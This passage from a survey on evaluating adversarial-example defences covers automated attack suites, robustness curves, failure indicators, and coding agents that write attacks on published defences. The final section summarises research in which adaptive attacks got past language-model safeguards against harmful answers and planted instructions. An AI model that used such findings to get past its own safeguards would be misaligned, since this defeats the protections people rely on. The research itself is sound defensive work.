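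Suppose that attack A breaks 300 of 1,000 pictures in 20 steps, or 15 per step, and attack B breaks 500 in 100 steps, or 5 per step. AutoAE adds A first because it breaks more pictures per step. If A breaks 280 of the 500 pictures that B breaks, adding B would break only 220 more, or 2.2 per step. If attack C breaks 60 of the remaining pictures in 20 steps, or 3 per step, AutoAE adds C before B, even though B would break more pictures.

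An attack adds nothing to a suite by breaking a picture that another attack in it already breaks, so its contribution can only shrink as the suite grows. Liu and colleagues use this to prove that AutoAE's suite reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best success rate possible with the same attacks and the same number of steps. This guarantee is loose, because if the best suite would break half the pictures, AutoAE's is certain to break only about 32%. The proof covers only the network and pictures used to build the suite, and does not extend to attacks outside the pool.

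Attack suites built on one network worked well on others. Liu and colleagues built one suite on a single adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network for l-infinity changes and another for l2 changes, then ran them without adjustment on 45 leading RobustBench models. For all but one model, the robust accuracy they measured was at least as low as that found by AutoAttack and an earlier automatic method. For 29 models, it was lower than the lowest previously known.

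All 45 models had met RobustBench's admission rules, so the test doesn't show how well the suites would work on randomised or iterative defences. A suite built by AutoAE runs the same attacks on every defence, as AutoAttack does. Liu and colleagues recommend the suites as minimal tests for new defences, the role Croce and Hein had proposed for AutoAttack.

### A whole curve instead of one radius

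Both methods measure accuracy at one radius. In July 2026, Scionis, Melis and colleagues proposed in *Adversarial Frontiers* to measure it at every radius, using attacks that, like FAB, look for the smallest change that fools the network. Suppose the smallest changes an attack finds for five pictures are 2, 5, 9, 12 and 20 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. That one run gives an accuracy of 80% at radius 4/255, 60% at 8/255 and 20% at 16/255.

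Scionis and colleagues took a pool of such attacks, including a version of Auto-PGD that shrinks its radius after each success and enlarges it after a failure. If every attack in the pool runs in full and the evaluator keeps the smallest change found for each picture, the resulting curve is the lowest the pool can produce. They call it the attack frontier. To rate a cheaper suite, they compare the areas under the two curves:

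AOI = (c · r − area under the suite's curve) / (c · r − area under the frontier)

AOI is the Attack Optimality Index, c is clean accuracy, and r is the radius at which the frontier reaches zero. If c = 0.9, r = 0.1, and the areas are 0.033 for the suite and 0.030 for the frontier, the index is 0.057/0.060, or 95%.

A greedy method like AutoAE's then divides a budget of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per picture among the attacks, counting each forward or backward pass as one query. Each larger suite extends the smaller one, so an evaluator can start with 4,000 queries and continue the same run later. Scionis and colleagues built the suites on 17 models and tested them on 13 others. The table shows on how many of the 13 the largest suite matched or beat AutoAttack:

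| Limit on the change | Whole curve | Usual radius only | Average accuracy at the usual radius, compared with AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 13 | 10 | 0.6 points lower |
| l2 | 12 | 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| l-infinity | 10 | 5 | 0.2 points higher |

AutoAttack remained slightly stronger at the l-infinity radii that most papers use. Over the whole l-infinity curve, the new suite was only slightly ahead, with an average index of 99.57% compared with about 99.2% for AutoAttack. These percentages measure how close each suite comes to the frontier of one pool of attacks, and the true curve may be lower than that frontier.

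The case for measuring a curve of robustness against perturbation radius is stronger when the purpose is to rank defences. Scionis and colleagues found that each of the ten ImageNet models moved at least two places in the ranking as the l-infinity radius varied, and 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places as the l2 radius varied. But they observed only one pair of models that swapped order under l-infinity perturbations at a radius larger than the usual one.

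They also suggest a way to save computation. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000, the evaluator can reject the new one, since more queries can only lower its curve. This is sound as long as the established defence's curve is close to its true robustness. But that curve is also an upper bound, and if the established defence masks its gradients, the curve may be too high and the evaluator may reject the better defence.

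The pool contains only white-box gradient attacks, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it can't faithfully evaluate defences that obfuscate gradients or contain steps without a derivative. Their suites are worse than AutoAttack for testing such defences because they lack Square Attack, which had exposed the weaknesses of k-Winners-Take-All and the front-end models of Boytsov and colleagues.

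### Checking whether the attack worked

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, took a different approach. Their program examines how an attack went and reports signs that it failed for technical reasons. Each of its six indicators has a suggested remedy:

| What the program checks | Likely fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | a step without a usable derivative | BPDA |
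| The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the picture | random or noisy gradients | EOT, or averaging over noisy copies |
| The attack found an adversarial example but returned a picture that isn't one | a programming error | return the best picture found |
| The best loss was still improving noticeably in the last ten steps | too few steps, or steps of the wrong size | change the settings |
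| The picture fools the substitute network but not the defence | an attack that ignores part of the defence | write a suitable loss or substitute |
| An attack with no limit on the change fails | a loss that leads to a dead end | write a different loss |

Some of these checks quantify advice from 2018 and 2019. The third concerns a fault that Pintor and colleagues were the first to identify. The PGD code in the four most widely used attack libraries returned the image from the last step even if an earlier step had fooled the network. A program can apply the third remedy automatically. Pintor and colleagues say that the last two remedies are hard to automate, and in those cases someone has to design an adaptive attack.

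They tried the method on seven defences whose original attacks were known or likely to have failed, using 100 pictures for each. The middle column gives the lower of two results from Auto-PGD, one with the cross-entropy loss and one with DLR. All figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Defence | Original attack | Auto-PGD | After the remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95 | 0 | 1 |
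| k-Winners-Take-All | 67 | 28 | 9 |
| Random input transformations | 32 | 12 | 0 |
| Group of disagreeing networks | 48 | 0 | 0 |
| Detector based on noise and attack steps, one part only | 77 | 3 | 1 |
| JPEG compression with distorted output scores | 74 | 51 | 1 |
| Deep neural rejection | 75 | 2 | 3 |

Auto-PGD did as well on four of the seven, to within one or two images. The remedies made a large difference on k-Winners-Take-All, the random transformations and JPEG compression, all of which have noisy or missing gradients. For JPEG compression, Pintor and colleagues applied BPDA to both the compression and the layer that distorts the scores, and chose a loss that produces confident mistakes.

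The DLR loss proved weak against deep neural rejection, a defence with an extra class for suspicious pictures. On pictures unlike its training data, this defence gives every class almost the same score. DLR divides by a difference between scores, so its denominator comes close to zero. The attack using DLR left the defence with 20% accuracy, while cross-entropy reduced it to 2%.

Two indicators still gave warnings for k-Winners-Take-All after the remedies, which suggested that the 9% estimate was too high. It probably was, because Pintor and colleagues had averaged across 2,000 noisy images, while Tramèr and colleagues had broken a network of the same kind almost completely using 20,000.

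Warnings are harder to interpret on defences that may be robust. Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD on six well-regarded models and concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable, because the unlimited attack failed on some pictures for every model. For a model by Rebuffi and colleagues, it failed on four or five of ten pictures, depending on the loss. When Scionis and colleagues tested a Rebuffi model four years later, their 12,000-query suite and AutoAttack both left exactly 61.9% accuracy. The two studies may not have tested the same network, and both suites could miss the same adversarial examples, but the agreement makes a large error in the original evaluation less likely. An unlimited attack can evidently get stuck on a few pictures even when the attack at 8/255 works well.

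A lack of warnings doesn't prove that an evaluation is sound. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which finds known kinds of bugs without showing that none remain. The method can still complement a fixed suite. It needs no black-box attack, whereas AutoAttack's warning about misleading gradients depends on the success of Square Attack, which is black-box. The unlimited attack should also give a warning for the front-end models, since gradient attacks without a limit still failed on some of their pictures.

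### Agents that write the attack

An agent here is a language model that can write and run code, read the output and decide what to try next. Unlike the search tools, it can read a defence's code and write a component that isn't already in a library.

*AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark from March 2025, tests how well agents can automate adaptive attacks. Its authors include Carlini and Tramèr, who had both claimed in 2020 that this couldn't be done. They started with 612,495 research papers from the previous ten years and used a simple text classifier to select about 10,000 on adversarial machine learning. A language model reduced these to 1,652 possible defences. The researchers then chose 211 by hand that had public code and differed from one another, leaving out most variants of adversarial training. Most of the code still wouldn't run after a few hours' work, so the final set has 51 implementations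 from 46 papers.

They added 24 implementations from a Google self-study course. These are also published defences, but the course's creators had rewritten them to be short and easy to analyse.

For each defence, the agent gets the code and 1,000 pictures and has to return altered versions within the usual limits, such as 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The benchmark counts the defence as broken if its accuracy on the altered pictures is less than half its clean accuracy. This threshold suits defences with inflated claims, but even a very good agent shouldn't be able to break every defence. The average RobustBench model in Bunzel's survey kept well over half its clean accuracy under AutoAttack, so it would probably count as unbroken. A break also doesn't show that the agent brought accuracy close to the defence's true robust accuracy.

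General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. The researchers therefore built an agent that works through four steps, which they tried with several language models. The table shows how many of the 51 research implementations got through each step with two versions of Anthropic's Claude:

| Step | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Run the defence in a form that an attack can use | 15 | 31 |
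| Make it differentiable | 12 | 22 |
| Carry out a single-step attack | 8 | 13 |
| Extend this to an iterative attack | 6 | 11 |

The agent's success on tidy course exercises is a poor guide to its success on real research code. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it broke 75% of the exercises and 13% of the research code, while with Claude 3.7 Sonnet it broke 54% and 21%. The paper is inconsistent about the 13% figure. Its table lists six successes, which is nearer 12%, and a chart caption gives nine, or 17%.

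Much of the difficulty came from old software and had little to do with adversarial robustness. Sixteen of the research implementations used the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, and no model broke any of them. The agents kept calling functions that don't exist in that version. Without those sixteen, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate would be 11 out of 35, or 31%.

Other failures involved obstacles human attackers also face. In one case the agent replaced a step that had no derivative with an invented gradient, the sum of the image's pixel values, which gave the attack no useful information. When a defence had obfuscated gradients that didn't lead to adversarial examples, the agent never found the right fix. Its successes therefore came mostly from getting the code to run and applying a standard attack. It hadn't yet done the part of the work that Tramèr and colleagues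 considered impossible to automate.

Later models did better. The July 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports that Claude Opus 4 broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the research implementations, while an ensemble of agents broke 87% and 37%. The models could have seen published attacks on some of the defences in training. This probably didn't help much in the early tests, where giving the model the relevant attack paper barely changed its success rate.

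In March 2026, the project's public list of runs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, included no model later than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody seems to have published results on the benchmark with a model from 2026. Language models have become much better at programming since mid-2025, so 37% is probably too low for current agents, but it is unknown by how much.

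The closest recent evidence comes from attacks on language models. In *Claudini* (2026), agents received a library of existing white-box attacks and repeatedly wrote and tested new ones. Their best algorithms outperformed more than 30 published methods. Without the library, the agents did significantly worse. Agents can evidently improve on human techniques when they start with good ones and have a score for checking whether each change helped. Attacks on image classifiers also provide such a score, which is the number of images they cause the classifier to mislabel.

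The 2020 claim is too strong as a general statement, because programs have adapted attacks to some defences without an expert's help. It still describes the hardest cases fairly well, at least on the published results. An agent cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence in the first tests, so it is a cheap addition to a fixed suite, and any valid adversarial example it finds lowers the upper bound. If it finds none, the designers still need an expert, because the agent may have failed to run the code.

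### The same dispute over language models

The choice between fixed and adaptive tests has arisen again for safeguards meant to stop language models from giving harmful answers or obeying instructions planted by an attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that designers typically test these safeguards on a fixed set of prompts or with weak optimisation. Attackers who adapted to each of twelve recent defences succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) retested seven safeguards against attackers who knew about them. The strongest safeguard let one attacker succeed 3% of the time and another, with a thirtieth of the search budget, 19% of the time. Automated adaptive attacks can also be too weak to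 be informative. In *APEX* (2026), the defence's designers tried one, found that it hardly improved on the original attacks, and left it out of their reported tests. They noted that the result applied only to that attack and model. The research organisation FAR.AI ranks safeguards by what it would cost an attacker to get past them. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a more than hundredfold difference in cost among four leading models, two of which withstood every attack FAR.AI ran.
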